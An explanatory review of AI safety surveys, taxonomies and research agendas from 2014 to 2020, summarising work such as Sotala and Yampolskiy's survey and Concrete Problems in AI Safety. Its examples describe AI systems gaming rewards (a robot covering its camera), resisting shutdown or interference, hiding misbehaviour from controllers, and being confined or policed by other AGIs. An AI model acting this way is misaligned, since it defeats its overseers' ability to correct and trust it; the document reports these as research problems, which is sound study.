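# Literature reviews and taxonomies that organized AI safety research, 2014–2020

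## What were the reviews of 2014–2020 trying to organize?

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It took shape as a field during the 2010s. Between 2014 and 2020, its researchers produced surveys, problem lists, frameworks and comparisons, each with its own system of categories. Some sort the ways society might respond to a danger, others sort technical problems or the relations between people and machines, and one compares whole plans for building a safe system.

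Researchers still disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gathers several common definitions, which differ on whether to include deliberate misuse. An influential 2016 definition covers only unintended harm from badly designed systems, while Wikipedia's also covers misuse. A taxonomy that follows the 2016 definition therefore needs no category for a criminal's hacking program.

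### AGI, existential risk and alignment

Much of the literature from these years concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI as a system at least as intelligent as people across a broad range of mental tasks. The earlier survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) also includes the ability to handle unfamiliar domains, and acknowledges that it draws a sharp line between narrow and general AI only for simplicity.

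The same survey defines a catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction. Many writers also use "existential risk" for any comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Alignment means making an AI system act according to the intentions or values of those it serves. Burden et al. (2023) note in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, that these could be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice matters because a system that faithfully serves one company may be bad for that company's neighbours.

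Many of the technical papers explain safety problems using reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number determined by a rule called the reward function. Training pushes the agent toward whatever behaviour collects the highest total.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. Such a robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the room holds three messes, each takes five steps to clean, and at every step the robot loses one point for each mess its camera can see. If it cleans, it loses 30 points in all: 15 while working on the first mess, 10 on the second and 5 on the third. If it instead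 spends one step dropping a cloth over the camera, it loses 3 points and then nothing more.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes this gap with two functions: a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R\*, which the agent never sees and which scores what the designers want, including safety. For the cleaning robot, R\* could count the messes actually in the room. Over the same fifteen steps, the robot that cleans scores −30 on R\*, while the robot with the cloth scores −45 and goes on losing three points a step. In real applications, nobody has R\* written down, and it exists only implicitly in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

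A robot with a cloth over its camera is a nuisance, but the classic argument for existential risk concerns the same gap in a system far more capable than its makers. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, which Burden et al. retell, a superintelligent system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone from interfering, because interference means fewer paperclips.

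One objection is that even if most goals would lead a system to behave this way, the systems people build may not. Most conceivable aeroplane designs have at least one window open, yet airliners do not fly like that, because engineers select against it. Burden et al. credit the comparison to a critic named Garfinkel, and they think the evidence is unclear on whether AI developers will manage the same kind of selection. Most of the documents from 2014 to 2020 leave that dispute aside and assume that the risk deserves work.

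### The literature around 2014

The worry was decades old. In the 1960s I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. Organizations came much later. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Online communities grew alongside them. Burden et al. describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical.

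The literature was also hard to find. The corrected reference list of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, gives a fair picture of the material. It includes posts on the blogs LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, essays on personal websites and a wiki page, as well as journal articles and conference papers. According to the LessWrong announcement of an earlier report version, a great many forum members had commented on drafts, and the report summarized more than 250 references.

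Even so, it does not cover the field's major book of 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book came out after Sotala and Yampolskiy had written their text, and they explain in a footnote that they had no time to work it in.

Machine learning researchers had a separate literature. Amodei and colleagues found plenty of existing work on robustness, risk sensitivity and safe exploration. They also listed neighbouring groups. One studied machines that interact with the physical world and had formally verified the American aircraft collision-avoidance system, but its methods often do not carry over to modern machine learning. Another, which they called the futurist community, included MIRI and the Oxford institute and worked at a more philosophical level. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the blog post that introduced their paper, called most earlier discussion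 of AI safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative".

Two technical agendas for AI safety had appeared before *Concrete Problems*, and researchers still had not agreed on the field's problems after it. At the end of 2017, Leike and colleagues wrote that the field "lacks a general consensus on its research problems", and they cited four recent attempts to list them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) simplifies this history a little when it traces the field from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems* and credits that paper with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda.

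AI safety research was still scattered in 2020. In *AI safety*, a statistical study of publications, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) warn that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets. Some of it existed only in blog posts and their comments, which made people more likely to reinvent each other's ideas. By then, MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe much of the thinking on existential risk from AI as informal or non-technical.

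*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, gives a different picture. It finds a wide range of safety concerns across the development and use of AI, and concludes that the usual split between near-term problems and long-term existential ones may oversimplify the field. The two pictures are compatible because the material a reviewer had to organize depended largely on where they started. Searching journals turns up a wide engineering literature, while starting from AGI leads to forum posts and technical reports.

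### Four kinds of document

The texts often called "reviews" serve different purposes. A literature review sorts existing work. Everitt and colleagues set out to provide an accessible, up-to-date collection of references, and they name the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy as their predecessor. They separately mention a group of texts they call "research agendas and problem collections".

A research agenda proposes problems for people to work on. Four days after the 2014 survey appeared, MIRI released Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's agenda for aligning superintelligence with human interests, which it presented in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Critch and Krueger credit that agenda with introducing the concept of alignment for AI systems. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) also call their *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* an agenda;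 it appeared in print in *AI Magazine* in December 2015. *Concrete Problems* and a second MIRI agenda, by Taylor et al. (2016) on advanced machine learning systems, also belong in this category.

A classification framework supplies categories for other people to fill. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened a blog for the safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a post that divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) quotes them as expecting later posts to broadly fit the same framework. Juric and colleagues also used it to organize their counts of technical papers.

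A comparison of proposals evaluates complete plans for building a safe system by the same criteria. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) is the model example. Earlier writers had mostly examined such plans one at a time. The overview judged eleven plans on four criteria, two about whether the resulting system would be aligned and two about whether the plan could compete with less careful ways of building AI.

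Reviews, research agendas and taxonomies overlap. *Concrete Problems* proposes new work but also reviews a good deal of earlier work, so Juric and colleagues class it as a survey of general AI safety, along with the Russell agenda and the two literature reviews. ARCHES is an agenda that contains a classification framework.

The distinction between literature reviews and agendas still matters because a gap means something different in each. If a topic is missing from a review, perhaps nobody had written about it, or perhaps the reviewers missed it. An agenda may omit a topic because the researchers chose other problems. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and problems involving several agents. They thought these were important but harder to build as small grid-shaped test environments. Hubinger considered only approaches that build advanced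 AI through machine learning, which excludes an international agreement not to build it.

These are the main documents in order of appearance.

| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Literature review |
| December 2014 | MIRI, agenda by Soares and Fallenstein | Research agenda |
| December 2015 | Russell and colleagues | Research agenda |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Research agenda |
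| 2016 | Taylor et al. | Research agenda |
| November 2017 | Leike and colleagues | Problem collection with test environments and a classification |
| May 2018 | Everitt and colleagues | Literature review |
| September 2018 | Ortega and Maini, in the post that Vika announced | Classification framework |
| February 2020 | Juric and colleagues | Literature review by publication counts |
| May 2020 | Hubinger | Comparison of proposals |
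| June 2020 | Critch and Krueger | Research agenda with a classification framework |

Alongside them ran a yearly review of AI safety organizations for potential donors, from 2016 to 2020.

### Four questions for every scheme

The documents are different enough to be hard to compare directly, but the same four questions apply to all of them. What does the scheme sort? What rule does it use to divide items into categories? Can an item fall into two categories, or into none? Who is the scheme meant for?

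How a taxonomy divides problems is often more informative than which problems it includes. *Concrete Problems* (Amodei et al.) and the Gridworlds paper (Leike et al.) both sort technical problems, and their lists overlap heavily: unwanted side effects, agents that game their reward, unsafe exploration, and environments that differ from training. But *Concrete Problems* divides them by where in the design process things went wrong, while the Gridworlds paper divides them by whether the reward function the agent observes (R) is the same as the performance function it is evaluated on (R\*). The two papers can therefore group the same problems differently without disagreeing about the problems themselves.

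The categories in these reviews often overlap, and some authors acknowledge it. Taylor et al. arrange eight research areas around two approaches: specifying the right values for a system, and making the system tolerate errors when the specification is imperfect. Some areas belong to both. Taylor et al. concede that the line can be blurry, because people also value avoiding a catastrophe that human mistakes might cause. This overlap would distort a count of papers by category, but it does little harm to someone looking for a problem to work on.

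A topic that fits no category is a more serious problem, because readers may take its absence as a judgment that it is unimportant. *Concrete Problems* deals with accidents, so it mentions the use of AI to attack people only in its closing pages, in a short list of related topics.

Other omissions reflect who each review was written for. Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted a map for "newcomers and veterans alike", while Hubinger assumed that readers already knew specialist terms such as mesa-optimization and deceptive alignment. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues addressed machine learning researchers, chose problems ready for experiments, and argued that extreme scenarios about superintelligence can lead to needless speculation. Critch and Krueger, who wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, found no direct discussion of existential risk in *Concrete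 Problems*, the Russell agenda, or even MIRI's 2014 agenda. Indifference is unlikely to explain the omission in MIRI's agenda, where Soares and Fallenstein wrote about superintelligence and warned that powerful AI could "cause catastrophic damage".

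## How did the 2014 survey sort responses to AGI risk?

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is the earliest of the main documents and covers the widest range of ideas. It collects proposals for responding to AGI risk, from banning the research to doing nothing, and sorts them by whether the safeguard acts on society, on the machine from outside, or within the machine's design.

In November 2012 Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser posted a draft of the survey, *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, for a week of public comment. They said they had never met anyone who knew all of the proposals, and had not known them all themselves. In 2013 MIRI published the survey as a technical report because it was too long for a journal, and recommended it to both researchers and complete beginners. Sotala, who did most of the writing, thought it contained at least every major kind of proposal. The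 physics journal *Physica Scripta* published it in December 2014.

The survey also includes its authors' opinion of each group of proposals. The announcement of the draft described its comments as coming from an "SI-ish point of view". SI was the Singularity Institute, the old name of MIRI, which Sotala gave as his affiliation.

### Two ways AGI could become dangerous

In one of the survey's two arguments for the risk, people hand over control gradually. Companies replace workers with software when the software is cheaper. Today's narrow systems often need a redesign for each new task, but an AGI could learn the task itself, so the jobs that still require flexibility create a growing incentive to build one. AGIs then make more and more of the decisions, and by the time anyone wants to replace them, too much depends on them to do so.

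The other argument is that AGIs could become powerful suddenly. By the time somebody writes the right software, there may be enough computers to run thousands or millions of copies at once. AGIs may also design faster computers and run on them, which would let them design the next generation sooner. Or an AGI may work out how to make a more intelligent AGI, which then makes one more intelligent still.

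AI development could start slowly and still finish quickly. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that as long as the work needs people, the human share limits how fast it can go. If a project takes 100 months of human work and machines take over half of it, finishing their half almost instantly, the project still takes 50 months. If they take over 99 percent, it takes one month.

Neither argument depends on the AGI being hostile. An AGI could do the damage out of indifference, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. Giving it better goals is difficult because human values are complex and leaving one out could ruin the result. In an example from Yudkowsky, an AGI that respects most human values but not novelty fills a solar system with minds that repeat a single perfect experience forever.

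Sotala and Yampolskiy judge the proposals against these dangers. They want a response that works whether AGIs gain power slowly or quickly, and still works when an AGI is more intelligent than the people overseeing it. They also raise the "frequently forgotten point" that one safe AGI does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, so a solution has to cover nearly all AGIs.

| Class | Where the safeguard acts | Groups of proposals |
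|---|---|---|
| Societal proposals | Laws, institutions and people | Do nothing; integrate AGIs with society; regulate research; enhance human capabilities; relinquish the technology |
| External constraints | Around the AGI | Confinement; enforcement by other AGIs |
| Internal constraints | In the AGI's goals and design | Oracle AI; top-down designs; bottom-up and hybrid designs; AGI Nanny; formal verification; motivational weaknesses |

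### Societal proposals

One response in the survey is to do nothing, which many people had argued for. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, this makes sense only for someone confident of at least one of four things: AGI is very remote, it would pose no major risk, nobody can do useful work on it yet, or it would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. A few writers had defended the last view.

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* rejects all four. On remoteness, it argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident that AGI is near or far. It also compares AGI to asteroids. Even if an impact that could end civilization happens as often as once in 100,000 years, the chance in any given century is only about 0.1 percent, yet people generally consider prevention worth studying.

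The economist Robin Hanson proposes integrating AGIs into society and relying on the law. If AGIs respected property rights, people could live comfortably on a small share of a much larger economy, just as pensioners keep their savings even though younger people could band together and take them. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with the example of horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the combustion engine arrived. All of them could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed.

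People who had lost their economic value would need someone to enforce their rights, and eventually only other AGIs would be strong enough to do it. Integration therefore needs safe AGIs before it can work, and it also needs a gradual transition. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" concludes that it is better to concentrate on designing safe AGIs, which could help even if the transition were sudden.

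The 2014 survey is more favorable to regulation. The most detailed plan it covers is Wilson's proposal for an international treaty, under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raises a "reasonable level of concern". If they decide it does, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time.

Sotala and Yampolskiy see many ways for a treaty on AGI research to fail. Nobody has a clear test for which research is dangerous, an AGI project is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and one country that refuses to cooperate might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They still support regulation, because international rules have worked for many other technologies and the alternative could be an arms race, which they rank among the worst possible scenarios. They do not know which form would work best.

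Enhancement means making people more capable so that they can keep up with AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy find uploading the most promising version. This means transferring the information in a human brain to a computer and running the mind there. An uploaded research team on fast hardware could do a lot of safety work before anyone else caught up.

AGI might arrive before uploading, though. Yudkowsky compares uploading to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, when it would be easier to learn aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747. The survey gives an opposing analogy, in which someone who knows nothing about architecture may do better to copy a sturdy house than to design a new one. It predicts that AGIs will eventually overtake uploaded minds, so it presents uploading as a way to buy time.

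Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider relinquishment viable at all. One advocate had pointed out that China renounced seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. They reply that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. They know of no comparable general-purpose technology that people have given up for good.

### External constraints

Confinement means keeping an AGI in a closed environment with limited access to the outside world. The more isolated the AGI is, the less useful it becomes. The philosopher David Chalmers observed that people could not even watch a perfectly sealed system, because watching it lets out some information that affects them.

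Yampolskiy's own compromise is to ask an AGI only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without a superintelligence. A researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask it which to investigate first. In principle the researcher would have found the better treatment anyway, so the AGI only saves time.

Sotala and Yampolskiy regard confinement as a first line of defence. They suggest developing cheap, ready-made confinement software for teams that build an AGI unexpectedly, since these teams might have made no serious security preparations and the AGI might still be limited enough for the software to hold it. They worry that teams would install the package and think they had done their duty. They also report that most writers think external constraints are useless against a truly superintelligent machine.

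Enforcement means using AGIs to guard other AGIs. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Oxford institute, proposed a chain in which people check a machine slightly more capable than themselves, that machine checks a slightly more capable one, and so on. Any machine in the chain could misjudge the next, and somebody still has to build a trustworthy first machine. Others proposed a community of roughly equal AGIs that would stop any member that misbehaved. Such a community might react faster than people could, but it would offer no protection if most members had the same flaw.

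### Internal constraints

Top-down designs start from an ethical theory that the machine is meant to follow. The survey covers Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, Kant's categorical imperative, utilitarianism and a "principle of voluntary joyous growth", under which an AGI would maximize happiness, growth and choice. Asimov's laws are too ambiguous to program, and a purely utilitarian AGI might alter people's brains so that they feel only pleasure.

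With value learning, designers don't have to write the theory down. In researcher Daniel Dewey's version, they give the machine a probability distribution over utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes according to what people might want. The machine then searches for the functions that best match people's actual preferences.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a household robot considers two such functions. Vacuuming now scores +10 if the owner mainly wants a clean floor and −10 if they mainly want quiet. At even odds, the expected score is zero. The owner then switches the robot off twice, and the robot raises its estimate of the probability that the owner mainly wants quiet to 90 percent. The expected score of vacuuming becomes 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so the robot waits.

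Most people's preferences are hard to infer. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that preferences change over time, contradict one another and include preferences about preferences. For example, an addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Yudkowsky's proposed solution, coherent extrapolated volition, is for an AGI to do what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together.

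On one reading, extrapolating people's values would mean modelling how the values of everyone on Earth would develop, and the AGI would have to behave safely long before it finished the calculation. There may also be several valid ways to extrapolate them, with no objective reason to choose one over another. Even so, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey" describes value learning as the only top-down approach that properly accounts for the complexity of human values.

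In bottom-up designs, the machine acquires moral behaviour through training or simulated evolution. Sotala and Yampolskiy are "very skeptical" of purely bottom-up designs, because an AGI that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. They object to reinforcement learning because people have to block every unintended way of earning the reward, as with the cleaning robot and its camera. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once proposed rewarding AGIs for human happiness, but he withdrew the idea because such a machine could earn its reward by modifying people to be happy against their will.

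The 2014 survey suggests that human-like architectures are more promising. An AGI that thinks much as people do might also learn values as people do, though nobody knows how close the resemblance would have to be. People are also an imperfect model, since they have long abused power and a relatively small injury can drastically change their behaviour.

Formal verification would require an AGI to prove, before changing its own code, that the change would leave its goals intact. Cryptographers have had mixed results with this kind of proof. Attackers have broken implementations of protocols that had been proved secure, because the proofs rested on assumptions that did not hold in practice. Sotala and Yampolskiy admit that proving anything about human values would be much harder and perhaps impossible. They still want researchers to try, because they see no other way to be highly confident that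 a system is safe.

Motivational weaknesses make an AGI easier to control without improving its values. One example is a goal that is easy to satisfy. Suppose an AGI gets 99 percent of its maximum reward for cooperating with people. If it rebels, it gets the full reward if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and it expects a 95 percent chance of success. Its expected reward for rebelling is therefore only 95 percent of the maximum, so it cooperates. However, the survey notes in a footnote that the AGI also has an incentive to hide anything its controllers might regard as misbehaviour.

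### The most promising responses

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy recommend regulation, merging with machines (their name for enhancement proposals such as uploading), confinement, oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. An oracle AI is an AGI that only answers questions. It could still be dangerous, because it might slant its advice toward getting more computing power if that would make its answers more accurate.

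An oracle's owners would also be tempted to let it act on its own. Financial firms already use algorithms that trade within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each decision. An oracle would be at a similar disadvantage to slower traders if a person had to approve each of its recommendations.

Sotala and Yampolskiy think that confinement, oracles and motivational weaknesses could help a careful team, but would not stop a careless one from building something dangerous or guarantee the safety of a sufficiently intelligent machine. Regulation could reduce the risk somewhat if it turns out to be feasible, and so could uploading if it arrives in time.

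In the long run, the 2014 survey favors AGIs that are safe even when they act freely. It expects value learning to be the most reliable approach if it can be made to work. A human-like architecture seems less reliable but possibly easier to build, since designers could copy mechanisms from the brain. Its main weakness is that less human designs may be more efficient and outcompete it. Both approaches would benefit from better formal verification.

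### Proposals that fit more than one class

Bans and sealed environments are easy to classify by where the safeguard acts. Safeguards with several parts are harder. Enforcement by other AGIs counts as an external constraint because it comes from outside the guarded machine, but it only works if the guards have good values. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that it is a variant of the internal proposals. They also compare it to integrating AGIs with society, so it partly fits all three classes.

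The AGI Nanny, an idea of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, appears in the survey twice. It is an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people that watches the Earth for dangers, prevents anyone from building a more advanced AGI, and hands over power after a fixed time. The survey mentions it under international surveillance, since it would be a form of regulation for everyone else on Earth, but discusses it mainly under internal constraints, because the proposal depends on the Nanny's goals. Another proposal combines legislation and design by having governments pass laws in a "legal machine language" that engineers could program directly into robots.

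Oracle AI better shows why the scheme is useful. A confined AGI that may only answer questions looks much like an oracle, but the survey puts them in different classes. The distinction matters because an AGI with other goals could pursue them if its confinement failed, while a true oracle would still only answer questions.

Alexey Turchin's chart, *AGI safety solutions map* (2015), began as an illustration of the survey and added three categories to the survey's original three. The first, "multi-level solutions", covers proposals that combine several kinds of safeguard. Turchin compares these to the upbringing of a child who learns from rules and example, comes to see why the rules matter, and also knows that the police are watching. The second covers using AI to create safe AI. The third, "meta-level", covers the general requirements for any theory of AI safety, which are not responses to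 the risk.

Turchin also separated simple solutions from complex ones. People already know how to carry out the simple ones, but most are weak. The complex ones could be much stronger, but they need extensive research and may not be ready in time. The survey makes a similar contrast between medium-term and long-term proposals, but its three classes do not capture it, since the medium-term recommendations come from all three.

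The classes also do not show whether a proposal would protect the world from every AGI or only from one, although Sotala and Yampolskiy insist that this difference matters. Turchin and Denkenberger made it their main division in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. They call a solution local if it affects a single AI and global if it affects any AI in the world. They consider most of the survey's proposals local, along with alignment itself.

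Turchin and Denkenberger then sort the global solutions by the number of advanced AIs: none, one or many, with a fourth group in which people are augmented or become part of the AI. The Nanny now fits clearly under "one", and AGIs that police each other fit under "many". They acknowledge that a local solution can become global, for example if an international agreement requires everyone to use it.

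### What the survey covers and what it lacks

The 2014 scheme is useful mainly because it covers policy and design together. Readers can see that integrating AGIs with society depends on someone knowing how to build safe ones, and that a safe design does little good unless other developers adopt it. Including "do nothing" also helps, because Sotala and Yampolskiy then have to explain why anyone should act.

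The survey has much less about machine learning. Reinforcement learning gets a few paragraphs, and neural networks appear briefly as systems that might learn moral principles too complex to write down. The nearest thing to an experiment on a safety measure is a set of small programs that learned general ethical rules from experts' judgments about conflicting duties. This was partly deliberate, since the survey left out machine ethics papers that seemed too focused on narrow AI, including most of the discussion of military robots.

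Most of their evidence is therefore theoretical argument and historical comparison. The example of the horses is a good reason to doubt that trade alone would protect people. But such comparisons can't show how often a trained system would find a way to seize its own reward, or whether a particular safeguard would stop it.

The journal version also does not cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Sotala and Yampolskiy added when they later reworked their text into two book chapters, one on the risks and one on the responses. They kept the three classes and added a few proposals, including researcher Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly. Their recommendations stayed almost the same, although by 2018 the field had grown well beyond the literature they first surveyed.

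## How did the early research agendas divide the technical problem?

Sotala and Yampolskiy hoped that AGIs would eventually be safe by design, but researchers who shared that hope still had to choose what to work on. Between 2014 and 2016, four groups published lists of research problems, and each divided the work by a different rule.

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what the designers of a machine more intelligent than any person would need to understand. Russell and colleagues sorted the ways a system can fail to behave as people want. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) looked for alignment problems that researchers could study in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by source.

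| Agenda | Rule of division | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | What designers must be able to do | Reliable agents; error tolerance; value learning |
| Russell and colleagues | How a system can fail | Verification; validity; security; control (beside economics, law and ethics) |
| Taylor and colleagues | Whether the work improves the goal or limits the damage from a flawed one | Eight problems, some of which do both |
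| Amodei and colleagues | Where the accident comes from | Wrong objective; objective too costly to evaluate often; bad behaviour while learning |

### Theory before machines

Soares and Fallenstein divide the technical problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals, and keeping the agent cooperative while its designers correct the mistakes in its first version. Four of their six research topics fall under the first challenge, reliability.

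Soares and Fallenstein defended this emphasis on theory with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence before anyone built a superintelligent machine.

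Decision theory is one of Soares and Fallenstein's four reliability topics. Suppose a program plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. With invented payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A program that treats its opponent's move as fixed will defect, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. But the copy runs the same code and makes the same move, so both get 3 points or both get 1. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory general theory for such cases. The problem is harder if the other program matches the first only 98 percent of the time.

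The other three reliability topics are about the limits of an agent's knowledge. An agent has to model a world that contains the agent itself. It may know exactly how a machine works and still be unable to calculate what the machine will do. And it may have to decide whether to trust a more intelligent successor, whose actions it cannot fully predict.

The test case for error tolerance is a shutdown button. The agent should switch off when someone presses the button, but should have no incentive to cause or prevent this. The example for value learning is a set of training data that labels happy people as good and suffering people as bad. The simplest pattern in such data may be "human-shaped things that look happy", and a machine that learned it might fill the world with smiling puppets. The aim was to build systems that notice when the data are ambiguous and ask for clarification.

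An anonymous reader in the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed, and said that even a primitive prototype had been immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein's paper contains a partial answer, which is that starting early is wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not show that theory written in advance will fit the machines people eventually build.

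### Four ways for a system to fail

Soares and Fallenstein called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out of their agenda because many people were already working on it. Russell and colleagues put it first among their four headings for computer science.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) divides the problem into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns whether a system that meets its formal requirements might still behave badly ("Did I build the right system?"). Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Control concerns human intervention once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

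"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) distinguishes verification from validity. Verification means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, an AI system's behaviour will satisfy requirements ψ. Even with a correct proof, the system can behave badly if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. For a robot vacuum cleaner, an assumption might be false because the house has a staircase the engineers didn't know about. A requirement to clean up as much dirt as possible would be wrong, because the robot could meet it by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The engineers should have required a clean floor.

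Russell and colleagues apply each heading twice, once to near-term systems and once to much more capable ones. For the more capable systems, verification covers systems that rewrite themselves, and validity covers learning human values. Security covers containing potentially dangerous systems, and control covers building corrigible systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown. Most of Soares and Fallenstein's topics therefore fit under these headings, though their reliability topics are split between verification and validity.

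The Russell agenda also covers jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability. One of its examples is that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. Economics, law and ethics have headings in the short-term half, but the long-term half has only the four technical headings, although more capable systems could affect jobs and the law far more.

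### Eight problems for machine learning

The 2016 MIRI agenda was based on the premise that future AGI may share many qualities with present-day machine learning, as Jessica Taylor explained in a talk that MIRI (2017) later published. Taylor and colleagues kept two of the earlier agenda's aims, specifying goals and tolerating errors, and left the theory of reliable agents to the other programme.

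MIRI's *New paper* (2016) groups three of the eight problems under the aim of reducing autonomy. These three concern systems that act on their users' short-term wishes. Such a system should notice when its training data do not settle a case, imitate people doing difficult tasks, and act in ways that help an overseer judge its work.

Taylor and colleagues retell a parable to show why a system should detect cases that its training data doesn't settle. In the parable, an army's neural network seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, but it had only learned to recognize brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the American ones on a cloudy day. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds and request help.

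The other five problems are to:

- give a system goals about the world instead of its own sensor readings
- teach it concepts that exclude strange borderline cases
- limit its side effects
- make it stop when the result is good enough
- remove its default incentives to deceive people or compete with them for resources

Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work on far more capable systems. They considered a safeguard unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system lacking information it could obtain.

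### The cleaning robot's five accidents

Amodei and colleagues attribute a harm to a wrong objective if it would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Two of their five problems, side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective.

In the side-effect example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster and its reward doesn't account for vases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for finishing the job and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes six. The robot scores 6 on the direct route and 4 on the detour, so it breaks the vase. If designers subtract 3 points for each object the robot disturbs, the direct route scores only 3, so the robot takes the detour.

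"Disturb" is hard to define in general. If designers penalize every difference from the room's original state, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving the chairs. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two examples of reward hacking: the robot that blinds itself, and one whose designers notice that good cleaning usually uses a lot of bleach. They reward it for using bleach, so it pours the bleach down the drain. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The vacuum cleaner that Russell and colleagues discuss under validity has the same kind of fault.

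Amodei and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, keeping the agent from understanding how its reward is generated. That might work for a simple robot, but it doesn't meet Taylor and colleagues' long-term standard, because a more capable system could work out how the reward is generated.

Amodei and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system on an objective that takes too much effort to evaluate often. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers but might also throw away someone's phone. Its designers could check every decision by asking people what they had lost, but not thousands of times during training. Amodei and colleagues propose showing the robot its true reward only occasionally and letting it learn signs of success that are easier to check. It might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a careful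 inspection fairly well, and later that checking for visible dirt works too. These signs can also mislead the robot, which brings back side effects and reward hacking.

Safe exploration concerns the harm a robot can do while experimenting. A cleaning robot should be able to try different ways to mop without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Designers can guard against dangers they know about, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. But they cannot list every danger in advance for a system that runs a power grid. One alternative is to allow only experiments from which a trusted backup program could recover.

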